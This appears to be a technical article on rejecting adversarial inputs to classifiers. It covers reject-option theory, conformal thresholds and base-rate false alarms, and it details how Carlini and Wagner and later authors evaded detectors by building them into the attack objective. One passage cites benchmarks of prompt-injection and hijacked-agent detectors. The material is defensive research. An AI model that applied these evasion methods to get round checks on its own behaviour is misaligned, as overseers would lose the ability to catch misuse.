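# Rejecting adversarial inputs as anomalies instead of classifying them

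## Rejecting an input instead of classifying it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "ship" for photographs and "spam" or "not spam" for emails. It computes a score for every class, usually turns the scores into probabilities, and returns the class with the highest one. That highest probability is its confidence. An ordinary classifier returns a class for every input, so one trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles will label even a picture of random static as an animal or a vehicle. Attackers can exploit this by altering an input so that an otherwise accurate classifier returns the wrong class. One family of defences adds a detector, which is a rule that accepts or rejects each input, alongside the classifier. If the detector rejects an input as anomalous, the input gets no class.

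Researchers call this the reject option, or abstention, and it predates adversarial attacks by decades. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, designed a system for reading characters degraded by bad printing or noisy circuits. It had one channel for each character and an extra channel for rejection, and one of Chow's aims was to minimize the error rate for a given rejection rate. What is now called Chow's rule assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and a penalty of c to a rejection, with c below one half. An answer that is right with probability p has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so answering has a lower expected penalty than rejecting only when p is above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the system answers only when p is above 0.8, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether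 p is 0.88 or 0.96.

The rule is only as reliable as the probability it uses. Bad printing distorts characters by accident, but an attacker searches for characters on which that probability is wrong.

### Adversarial examples and robustness bounds

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)) traces the idea to spam filters in 2004. It dates the method that made the idea famous to 2013, when two groups independently used a classifier's gradients to work out which small changes would mislead it most. Attacks can also use physical objects. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames, and road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers.

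To measure a defence, researchers first limit how far the attacker may change an image. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε, is a distance between the original image and the altered one. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixel values. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single difference. The usual test images, from a collection called CIFAR-10, are 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one number by half the full range, or spread the change evenly and shift all 3,072 by a little over two steps each.

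A robustness bound is the distance from an ordinary input within which someone has tested or proved that the classifier's answer stays correct. Testing means that strong attacks searched within that distance and found no wrong answer, though a better attack might still find one. A certificate is a proof, for one input, that the answer is the same everywhere within a stated distance, called the certified radius. It holds against any attack that stays within that radius.

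Tested robustness still falls well short of what one would want. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened classifiers from a public leaderboard with the best ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of untouched images correctly, about six points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%. Its accuracy falls to 75.28% when an attacker may make ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. For roughly 18 images in every 100, then, the model classifies the original correctly but gets a version changed within that limit wrong. The test does not measure robustness to larger changes.

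### The missing original

If a classifier is reliable only on some inputs, it is natural to let it answer where it is known to be reliable and reject everything else. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines a system as robust on an ordinary input x if it classifies x correctly and, for every changed version x̂ within ε of x, either classifies x̂ correctly or rejects it. The robust accuracy with detection is the share of ordinary inputs on which the system is robust. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, because otherwise a detector that rejected everything would score perfectly.

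The bound limits the distance from x, but the detector receives only x̂. If it had both, it could measure the distance between them or, better, ignore x̂ and classify x. Comparing x̂ with stored training images does not help, because a new, unaltered photograph differs from every training photograph by far more than 8/255. The same array of pixels could be an untouched picture or the result of an attack, and it comes with no label to distinguish the two.

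The detector must therefore use a score computed from x̂ alone as a proxy for the missing distance. The simplest score is confidence. Another is the margin, which is the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. Others measure how far the network's internal activity lies from the activity produced by the training data. A certificate computed around x̂ can also be used, though it describes the surroundings of x̂, while the bound was about the surroundings of x. Any of these proxies may separate attacked from ordinary inputs very well on the attacks its designer tried. But an attacker who knows both the classifier and the score can look for a change that fools the classifier while keeping the score unremarkable. Such adaptive attacks defeated most of the early detectors.

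### Three ways to fail

A plain classifier can fail only by assigning the wrong label. Adding a detector creates other ways to fail, and papers differ in which failures they count.

A detector can fail in two ways. In a miss, it accepts an attacked input and the classifier gets it wrong. In a false alarm, it rejects an ordinary input. The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it rejects. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector can reach 100% detection by rejecting everything and 0% false alarms by rejecting nothing.

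The third failure, which gets less attention, occurs when an attacker causes the detector to reject an input it would otherwise have accepted, either by altering the input slightly or by tampering with the data used to set the threshold. The attacker's aim is to deny service rather than to produce a wrong answer. In NIST's vocabulary, this attack violates the system's availability, while fooling the classifier violates its integrity. Tramèr's definition doesn't count this as a failure. If x is a stop sign and x̂ is the same sign with a small sticker, rejecting x̂ counts as a success under that definition, even if the car urgently needed an answer.

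### Unusual inputs and attacked inputs

Detectors for adversarial examples are closely related to detectors for out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike those drawn from the training distribution, whether or not an attacker made them. The two kinds of input overlap, but neither includes all of the other, so a detector for one may not be a good substitute for a detector for the other.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier of lung scans trained only on scans made before 2019. Scans of COVID-19 patients are out of distribution for it, even though nobody has attacked it. The paper's other example is a filter for explicit images, which spammers evade with crude methods such as laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture. Those pictures are both adversarial and unusual. They also lie far outside any small ℓ∞ budget, so a robustness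 bound for small changes does not cover them. By contrast, a photograph of a dog in which every pixel value has moved by at most 8/255 may well be adversarial, but to a person it is still an ordinary photograph of a dog. It is also closer to its original than two independent photographs ever are to each other.

This last case does not fit the usual scheme well. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021), a survey of the field, divides rejections into two types. Ambiguity rejection is for regions where the model cannot learn the right relation between input and class, for instance because the classes overlap there. Novelty rejection is for inputs too dissimilar to anything in the training set, and the survey lists adversarial examples under this heading, along with broken sensors and gradual drift in the data. That is right for the coloured rectangle but doubtful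 for the dog, because whether the picture counts as dissimilar depends entirely on the measure, and a measure that detects a broken camera may not flag this picture. Ambiguity rejection is a doubtful fit for the dog too, since attackers can make a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Setting a threshold from ordinary inputs

Most detectors reduce an input to one score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Because the designer does not know what future attackers will send, the standard way to set the threshold is to ignore attacks and take a percentile of the scores on clean inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does this with clean images for a detector guarding models that take both pictures and text. For a target false alarm rate of 2%, it sets the threshold at the 98th percentile.

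With slightly more careful counting, a percentile comes with a guarantee. The method is called conformal anomaly detection, and Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, set it out as follows. Put aside n ordinary inputs that played no part in building the detector, and compute their scores, where higher means more unusual. These are the calibration scores. When a new input arrives, let r be the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one, and compute

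p = (r + 1) / (n + 1).

Reject the input if p is no larger than the false alarm rate one is willing to tolerate.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration scores and the tolerance is 1%. With r = 9, p is 10/1,001, just under 1%, and with r = 10 it is 11/1,001, just over. So the detector rejects exactly when nine or fewer calibration scores equal or exceed the new one, which means the new score is above the 991st smallest. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. Ten of those places lead to rejection, so the chance of rejecting the input is 10/1,001, and ties can only lower it. Cutting at the 990th smallest score, as a naive reading of "99th percentile" suggests, would add an eleventh place and push that chance above 1%.

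The 1% is an expected rate, averaged over all possible calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, object that an operator has only one such set. If scores have no ties, then under the standard distribution of ranked values the true long-run false alarm rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95 in 100 calibration sets of this size, and above 1% for a little under half of them. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that hold for the operator's own set with a probability the operator chooses beforehand, but the detector then catches fewer true anomalies.

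The guarantee also holds only if new inputs keep coming from the same source. If someone replaces the camera, for example, the old scores no longer apply to the new pictures.

The false alarm guarantee does not cover attacked inputs. The proof assumes that the new score is interchangeable with the calibration scores, but an attacker chooses an input deliberately instead of drawing it at random. Calibration does not prevent that input from having an average score. For example, suppose a detector's score is a random number unrelated to the input. Calibrated on 1,000 draws, this detector has the same expected false alarm rate, just under 1%, by the same proof, and it catches about 1% of attacks. Hennhöfer and colleagues make the general point that the quality of the score does not affect the validity of the guarantee, only how much the detector finds.

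### Rare attacks and false alarms

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low. Whether it is depends on how many ordinary inputs there are for each attack.

Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are attacks. The detector catches 99 of the attacks, but it also rejects 9,999 of the other 999,900 inputs, so fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,098 alarms is real. Ignoring how rare attacks are when interpreting an alarm is the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) brought it to computer security with the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, the same ratio as the attacks above, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

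The table below varies the false alarm rate and keeps the 1,000,000 inputs, the 100 attacks and the 99% detection rate fixed. The last column follows from the conformal formula. Because p is always at least 1/(n + 1), a low target false alarm rate needs a large calibration set before the method can reject anything.

| False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Fewest calibration scores needed |
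|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% | 9,999 |
| 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% | 99,999 |

Holding the detection rate at 99% is optimistic, because raising the threshold to reduce false alarms normally lets more attacks through. Even with that assumption, at least half the alarms are false until the false alarm rate drops below one in 10,000.

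Axelsson reached a similar figure for a small computer network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of alarms would be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop checking them. False alarms can therefore weaken security as well as waste time. Axelsson repeats old advice to defeat burglar alarms in the daytime, when the staff have grown used to false ones.

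Current detectors also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a language model will read. One detector ranks injections above harmless text almost perfectly, but the share of its alarms that are true falls from 89.3% when one input in ten is an attack to 7.0% when one in 1,000 is. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with a seemingly respectable headline ranking score of 0.879 out of 1, and found 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks. That detector flagged 11.8% of plainly benign runs but 38.7% of benign runs chosen to be hard to classify, so the false alarm rate depends on which benign runs the tester includes.

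One can also try to control the share of false alarms among all alarms directly, usually with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Hennhöfer and colleagues build into their software. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most k/m times the tolerated share, and flags those k inputs. In the example above, with only 1,000 calibration scores, no p-value can be smaller than 1/1,001. To hold false alarms to a tenth of all alarms, the procedure would need nearly 10,000 inputs at that minimum. There would be only about 1,100, even if every attack were among them, so the procedure would almost certainly flag nothing.

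The number of false alarms also depends on how often inputs arrive. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) sets a false alarm level of 0.1% for data sampled every ten seconds, and notes that this produces a false alarm roughly every three hours when nothing is wrong.

### After a rejection

The cost c in Chow's rule depends on what the system does with a rejected input. If c is low, the threshold can be strict.

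The most common answer is to send rejected inputs to a person for review. Hendrickx and colleagues see this as appealing because the machine handles most inputs and people handle only the doubtful ones. NIST describes a case, first reported by Apruzzese and colleagues, in which a commercial detector of phishing web pages sent pages it was uncertain about to security analysts. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such pages. The attackers had used only simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. Reviewing that many pages is feasible, but in the example of a million inputs, reviewers spending two minutes on each alarm would need about 340 hours to find 99 attacks.

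Review can happen after classification. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a platform could classify images immediately, then run a daily check and send the rejected images to an inspector, who can still take down any that are offensive.

Another option is a second check that takes more effort than the first and does not rely on the same input. For voice fraud, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of calling the customer back before a large transfer. A false alarm then leads to one extra phone call, which may be acceptable before a large transfer but would not be for routine calls. Attacks are also likely to make up a larger share of large transfers than of all calls, so limiting checks to large transfers should raise the proportion of alarms that are real. In the paper's worked example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of ordinary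 interactions. When one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, 8.3% of its alarms are real, and this rises to 47.6% when one in 100 is.

Machines that act in the physical world often have no time for either. A robot arm or a vehicle can instead stop until the input makes sense again or a person takes over. How safe that is depends on where the machine is, and it lets anyone who can force a rejection stop the machine.

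## Ten detectors from 2016 and 2017 and how attackers stayed undetected

By 2016, attempts to make neural networks classify adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, and several research groups turned to detecting them instead. They believed that adversarial examples differ intrinsically from natural images, whatever attack produced them. If so, a detector could look for that difference without needing the original image. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this belief on ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all ten.

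The ten detectors belong to four families. Three train a second network, or an extra part of the first, to recognise adversarial examples. Three use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions along which a set of images varies most. Two test whether an input fits the distribution of natural images. The last two randomise the network or blur the image, on the theory that this will change the label of an adversarial image but not of a natural one.

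Carlini and Wagner used an attack they had published earlier. Given an image x and a wrong class t, it searches for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′).

The first term is the squared ℓ2 distance from the original image x. In the simplest version, ℓ is the amount by which the best other class outscores t, or zero once t scores highest. The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how each pixel affects the total and shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it. The attacker finds the weight c by trial, since the class never changes if c is too small and the image moves further from x than necessary if c is too large.

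This attack has no fixed perturbation budget. It searches for the nearest adversarial example, and the average distance to it, called the mean distortion, measures how good the defence is. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the mean distortion for an unprotected network was 2.05, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 7% of the brightness range.

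### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data and find inputs that fool it, which often fool the real system too.

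Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker, mainly because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. For instance, Metzen and colleagues attached a detection network to the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and it detected 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train detected 81%, with a false alarm rate of 28%.

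### An extra class for adversarial examples

Grosse and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on N classes, attacked every training image, and labelled the results as class N + 1, "adversarial". They then trained a new network on the original and attacked images. The system rejects any input the new network puts in the extra class.

Against zero-knowledge attackers on MNIST, the network rejected 98.5% of attacked images and classified half of the rest correctly, so fewer than one attack in a hundred succeeded. Carlini and Wagner then aimed the same attack at the new network. It succeeded every time, and the mean distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

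The new network is a classifier with one extra class, "adversarial", so an attacker only has to make the target class outscore all the others. The network had been trained to recognise adversarial examples for its predecessor, but it had adversarial examples of its own, and an attacker with limited knowledge could find them. Carlini and Wagner trained two protected networks on separate halves of the data, attacked one, and tested the resulting examples on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with a mean distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither network was protected.

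Gong and colleagues kept the detector as a separate network, so the attacker had two networks to fool. Carlini and Wagner combined them into one function that keeps the classifier's N scores and adds another, equal to the classifier's top score multiplied by one plus the detector's output. The added score is the highest exactly when the detector's output is positive, which means the detector would reject the image. An attack on the combined function again succeeded every time, with a mean distortion of 2.31.

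### The black border around MNIST digits

Principal component analysis sorts directions by how much the training images vary along them, from most to least. The images barely vary along the last components. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial examples put unusual weight on these components and proposed using this to detect them.

Carlini and Wagner reproduced the finding on MNIST and traced it to the way the dataset's makers had framed the digits. Each digit sits in the middle of a black frame, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. The last components consist mostly of those pixels, and the last 74 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. A typical attack changes pixels all over the image, including a few at the border, and the detector had picked up this real difference in the border pixels. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs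 fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference.

Even on MNIST, an attacker who knows about the detector can change only the early components and leave the late ones alone. Bhagoji and colleagues hoped this restriction would make attacks much harder, and built a classifier that used only the early components. With 25 components, it was nearly three times as hard to fool as the same network with all 784. But that network was already weak, and an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was both more accurate and harder to fool.

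### Kernel density

Feinman and colleagues looked at the network's last hidden layer, where images of the same class tend to produce similar activity. Write h(x) for that activity on input x, and X_t for the training images in the class t that the network has assigned to x. The score is

KDE(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²), summed over all s in X_t.

Each training image contributes nearly 1 if its activity is close to that of x and nearly 0 if it is far away. The parameter σ sets what counts as close. A high score means x looks typical of its class. The detector rejects x if the score is below a threshold τ.

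On CIFAR-10 this detector failed even on adversarial examples that weren't designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with its nearest adversarial example and found that the adversarial image had the higher likelihood 80% of the time, so no choice of τ could reliably separate the two.

On MNIST the detector caught the standard attack. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty to the attacker's objective that was zero once the image's density exceeded that of the median training image. This target is stricter than passing the detector, because a threshold that rejected such an image would also reject about half of the ordinary ones. The attack worked, but the mean distortion rose to 3.81, enough for people to begin noticing that something is wrong with the digits. An attacker without the defender's data did equally well using a separate 5% of the training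 images.

### Dropout, the hardest of the ten

Feinman and colleagues also proposed a detector based on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. The detector runs the input through the network about 30 times with different parts switched off, adds up the variances of the output probabilities, and rejects the input if the sum is above a threshold. On MNIST, with a threshold of 0.02, it detected 96% of the inputs produced by two simple attacks, with a false alarm rate under 1%. It also detected 75% of Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

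Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade the detector by combining it and the classifier into one function, as they had for Gong's detector, but it still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. The search was failing because the variance depends on the network's output probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude during a search, so no single value of c balanced the objective throughout.

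Carlini and Wagner then left the variance out of the objective. They fixed several random versions of the network and looked for an image that all of them would assign to the target class. If enough versions do, a new random version almost certainly will too, so the variance will be low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The mean distortion was 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, about five times the figure without the detector, though a person still cannot see a change of that size in a CIFAR-10 photograph. They called this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken, and thought randomisation was the most promising direction for further work.

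### Staying inside the accepted region

Like the class scores, a detector's score is a function of the pixels. A threshold on that score divides all possible images into those the detector accepts and those it rejects. An attacker needs an image close to the original that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts.

The attacker can handle the last requirement by adding a penalty to the objective that is zero inside the accepted region and grows as the score moves past the threshold. When the image is outside the region, the penalty's gradient shows which pixel changes would bring it back. When the image is inside, only the distance and the class affect the search. So if a detector's score has usable gradients, the attacker can use them to evade it. The detector stops the attacker only if no image meets all three requirements, or if the search cannot find one. Tramèr later proved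 a theorem that helps explain why detectors so rarely rule out every such image.

Wagner had described the same situation fifteen years earlier. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studied intrusion detectors that monitor system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. One detector, pH, recorded every run of six consecutive calls that a program made in normal use and treated unfamiliar runs as signs of an attack. An undetected attack exists exactly when the detector accepts some sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. Wagner and Soto called such an attack a mimicry attack because it imitates the program's normal behaviour.

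To test this, Wagner and Soto took a published attack and let a search program pad it with calls that have no effect. The program found no version that would pass as normal, because the attack needed some calls that never appeared in the record of normal behaviour. They then replaced those steps with others that did comparable harm, and the program found a sequence with no unfamiliar runs of calls. Changing the alarm threshold would not have helped, because the detector had no unfamiliar runs to count.

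A computer can calculate the overlap for pH exactly in under a second. Nobody can do that for a large neural network, so attackers search with gradient descent, which may miss an image that meets all the requirements. A failed attack on a neural detector is therefore weak evidence that the detector works.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

After 2017, more designers of defences tested them with adaptive attacks, but often poorly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences that had appeared at leading conferences and been tested by their designers with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that an attack must be fitted to each defence by hand.

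In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) identified a flaw in the adaptive attack usually used to test detectors. The attack minimises the classifier's loss plus λ times the detector's score. The search can lower this sum by pushing the detector's score further below the threshold than it needs to be, while the classifier still gives the right answer. It can also fool the classifier thoroughly while the detector still rejects the image. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses up its limited perturbation budget on a goal it has already met. The right λ may even change during a single search.

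They proposed two remedies. Selective descent changes the image until the classifier assigns it the target class, then changes it to evade the detector, and returns to the classifier if the image loses the target class. Orthogonal descent does the same but removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. They tested both on detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table gives the share of attacks that produced a randomly chosen wrong class without being detected, with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value and the detector's threshold set for 5% false alarms.

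| Detector | What it looks for | Attack success in the designers' own tests | Best result of Bryniarski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | traces of patterns planted in the network during training | 2% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | unusual activity in the network's dense layers | at most 13% | 83% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | disagreement with a second classifier that sees a transformed image | at most 9% | 93% |
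| Steganalysis | odd differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

With a perturbation budget of about 8/255, the attacks succeeded 100% of the time against all four detectors. The steganalysis result is for a reimplementation that replaced the original's final classifier with a small neural network.

### Empirical detectors in 2025 and 2026

Some newer detectors still assume that adversarial inputs differ intrinsically from ordinary ones. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, observed that an adversarial change tends to grow sharply at a small number of a network's layers. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, at least one layer amplified the change beyond the normal range in 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of images with harmless edits. Measuring this requires the original image, which a detector does not have. Their detector instead uses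 small networks, trained on ordinary images, to reconstruct the activity of earlier layers from that of the last one, and checks for large errors concentrated in a few layers. It also checks how stable the output is when the image changes slightly, and combines the two results. Yun and colleagues report that it performs well on three image collections against standard attacks, which target only the classifier.

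In *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far described a detector they had trained on attacks against the detector itself. They leave the classifier unchanged and add a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of it. Each training attack searches for an image that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class and whose true class the verifier fails to recognize. The attack also tries to make the classifier's internal activity resemble the wrong class's "signature", a record of the typical levels of up to 256 internal values on genuine members of that class. The verifier then learns to give these images their original labels and to agree with the classifier on clean images.

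The signatures are used only during training. The detector's score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's chosen class. If the classifier returns "ship" and the verifier gives "ship" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8. Each class has its own threshold, the 95th percentile of the scores of clean calibration images that the classifier put in that class. On test images, the false alarm rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%.

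Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector on the image datasets CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of street numbers) and STL-10. At a 5% false alarm rate, it detected 39% to 47% of ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, and at a 1% rate it detected 22% to 29%. With the per-class thresholds, 51% to 58% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the detector. Older scores such as plain confidence let through at least 97% when attacked in the same way.

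The detector missed about 95% of ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 3.0 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10. The verifier had been trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 budget is also larger than the ℓ∞ budget, since changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of only about 1.74.

The detector did better against attacks without the signatures, letting through 51% instead of 57% on CIFAR-10, although the verifier became less accurate on clean images. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed the training on attacks instead, 99.8% got through. The detector therefore works because the verifier is a second classifier that has become partly robust. As usual, robustness lowered accuracy on clean images, and the verifier classified 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the original classifier.

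That robustness may be more useful in the classifier than in a detector. The original classifier has almost none, since targeted attacks on it succeeded at least 96% of the time. If 57% of those attacks also pass the detector, the system withstands attack on roughly 40% of CIFAR-10 images. The best hardened classifier, without a detector, still classifies 75.28% correctly under attack at the same budget. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the attacks differ and the detector was tested with a fairly small network.

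The test behind the 51% to 58% is good in several respects. As Carlini and Wagner had recommended, *Learning to Verify* uses strong iterative attacks aimed at the detector, reports results at a 1% false alarm rate, covers more than one dataset and has public code. But it reports no selective or orthogonal attack. Its three ℓ∞ attacks gave results within about one percentage point of each other. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because all three rely on closely related gradient steps. Each attack also aimed at one preassigned wrong class. A real attacker could try all nine and keep whichever got through, so the true bypass rate is probably higher.

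The test of a related detector has a more visible weakness. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) adapted a detector built for one classifier to work with another. They report an average ranking score of 0.877, meaning that the detector scores a random attacked image higher than a random clean one 87.7% of the time. At a fixed threshold, 70.8% of its decisions were right. Their attacks minimise the kind of weighted sum that Bryniarski and colleagues warned about, with both weights fixed at 1. More steps should make evasion easier, but the detector's ranking score was higher against the 100-step attack (0.912) than against the single-step attack (0.836). Perturbation waste would explain this, although images from one-step attacks that fail to fool the classifier may also look more like clean ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call for tests with stronger adaptive attacks.

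Attackers who can only send queries to a classifier usually need many similar ones to find an adversarial example, so a "stateful" detector looks for sequences of similar queries instead of judging each input alone. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), two standard query-based attacks never succeeded against the proposed detector, and an adaptive attack succeeded only by adding a great deal of noise to the image. Stateful detection does not protect against attackers who search elsewhere, such as Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker, who worked on a substitute network and would have had to send the real system only the finished image.

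## Training a classifier to lose confidence outside its tested range

Most of the detectors in the previous section were added to an already trained classifier. Another approach is to train the classifier itself to be less confident on altered images, and then reject every input on which its confidence is low.

An ordinary classifier's confidence is not a reliable way to reject adversarial inputs, because attacks tend to raise it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measured how often an attacked image gets lower confidence than a clean one, using 14 models and attacks not designed to evade the detector. This happened 37% of the time with changes of up to 2/255, but only 2.3% of the time with changes of up to 8/255. At the larger size, a confidence threshold would reject clean images and keep the attacked ones.

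### Ordinary adversarial training

The standard way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, which means attacking the network throughout training and teaching it the right answer each time. Formally, it looks for the network parameters w that minimise the average over training images of

max L(f(x + δ; w), y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here f gives the class probabilities, y is the true class, and the loss L is large when f gives y a low probability. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent. This attack starts from a random point within ε of the image, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the result back within range whenever it is more than ε from the image.

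Adversarial training teaches a network to give a confident, correct answer everywhere within a distance ε of a training image, a region called the ε-ball. It doesn't constrain the network's answers to attacked images outside the ball. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) found that networks trained this way often switch to a wrong answer just past the ball's edge, still with high confidence.

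The requirement can also be impossible to meet inside the ball. If two images with different labels lie exactly ε apart, each is a permitted alteration of the other, so ordinary adversarial training requires both labels at both points. Stutz and colleagues prove that the best it can do is give both images the label of the more common one, which misclassifies the rarer one. They offer this as one reason why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images.

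### A training target that fades with distance

Stutz and colleagues change what the network should answer on an attacked image. With K classes, the target is

λ · (all probability on the true class) + (1 − λ) · (probability 1/K on every class),

where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ. The exponent ρ controls how fast the true label fades, and they set it to 10.

With ten classes, the target for an untouched image is a probability of 1 on the true class. At a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.9 to the power 10, or about 0.35, so the target for the true class is 0.35 plus a tenth of the remaining 0.65, or about 0.41. At half the budget, λ is about 0.001 and the target is 0.101, barely above the 0.1 of a random guess. At the edge of the ball and beyond, the target is 0.1 for every class.

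This indirectly addresses the problem of the missing original. Unlike a deployed detector, the trainer has the original and knows how far each attacked image is from it. The network can therefore learn to lower its confidence as that distance grows.

The training attack also differs from the one in ordinary adversarial training, which lowers the probability of the true class. Here, the attack raises the probability of the most likely wrong class, because an attacked image only does harm if the network is confident in a wrong class. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their ordinary labels. In the example of two images ε apart, a network trained this way classifies both correctly, because the attacked versions no longer have labels that conflict with those of the clean images.

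### Results after thresholding

Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold without using any attacks. They took 1,000 held-out images and chose a threshold that kept at least 99% of those the network classified correctly. The false alarm rate, counted only over correctly classified images, is therefore at most about 1%. On SVHN, a dataset of street-number photographs, the threshold was about 0.6.

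They then altered every test image with adversarial attacks and measured the share of wrong answers among the images that got an answer. An image counts as answered if either its original or its altered version passes the threshold. For each image, they kept the most confident wrong answer from any attack, using up to seven attacks for each distance and up to 50 random restarts.

The table compares this method with ordinary adversarial training, which used the same half-clean batches and also had a threshold. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary adversarial training and the second is for the confidence-calibrated version. Both methods used only ℓ∞ changes in training, of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 (just under 8/255) on the other two datasets. The ℓ1 distance is the total size of the changes, and the ℓ0 distance is the number of values changed.

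| Error after thresholding (%) | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.0 / 0.1 | 2.5 / 2.1 | 15.5 / 6.7 |
| ℓ∞, the trained budget | 1.7 / 7.4 | 56.0 / 39.1 | 62.7 / 68.4 |
| ℓ∞, larger (0.4 on MNIST, 0.06 elsewhere) | 100.0 / 11.9 | 88.4 / 53.1 | 93.7 / 92.4 |
| ℓ2 (3 on MNIST, 2 elsewhere) | 81.5 / 0.3 | 99.4 / 29.0 | 98.4 / 52.2 |
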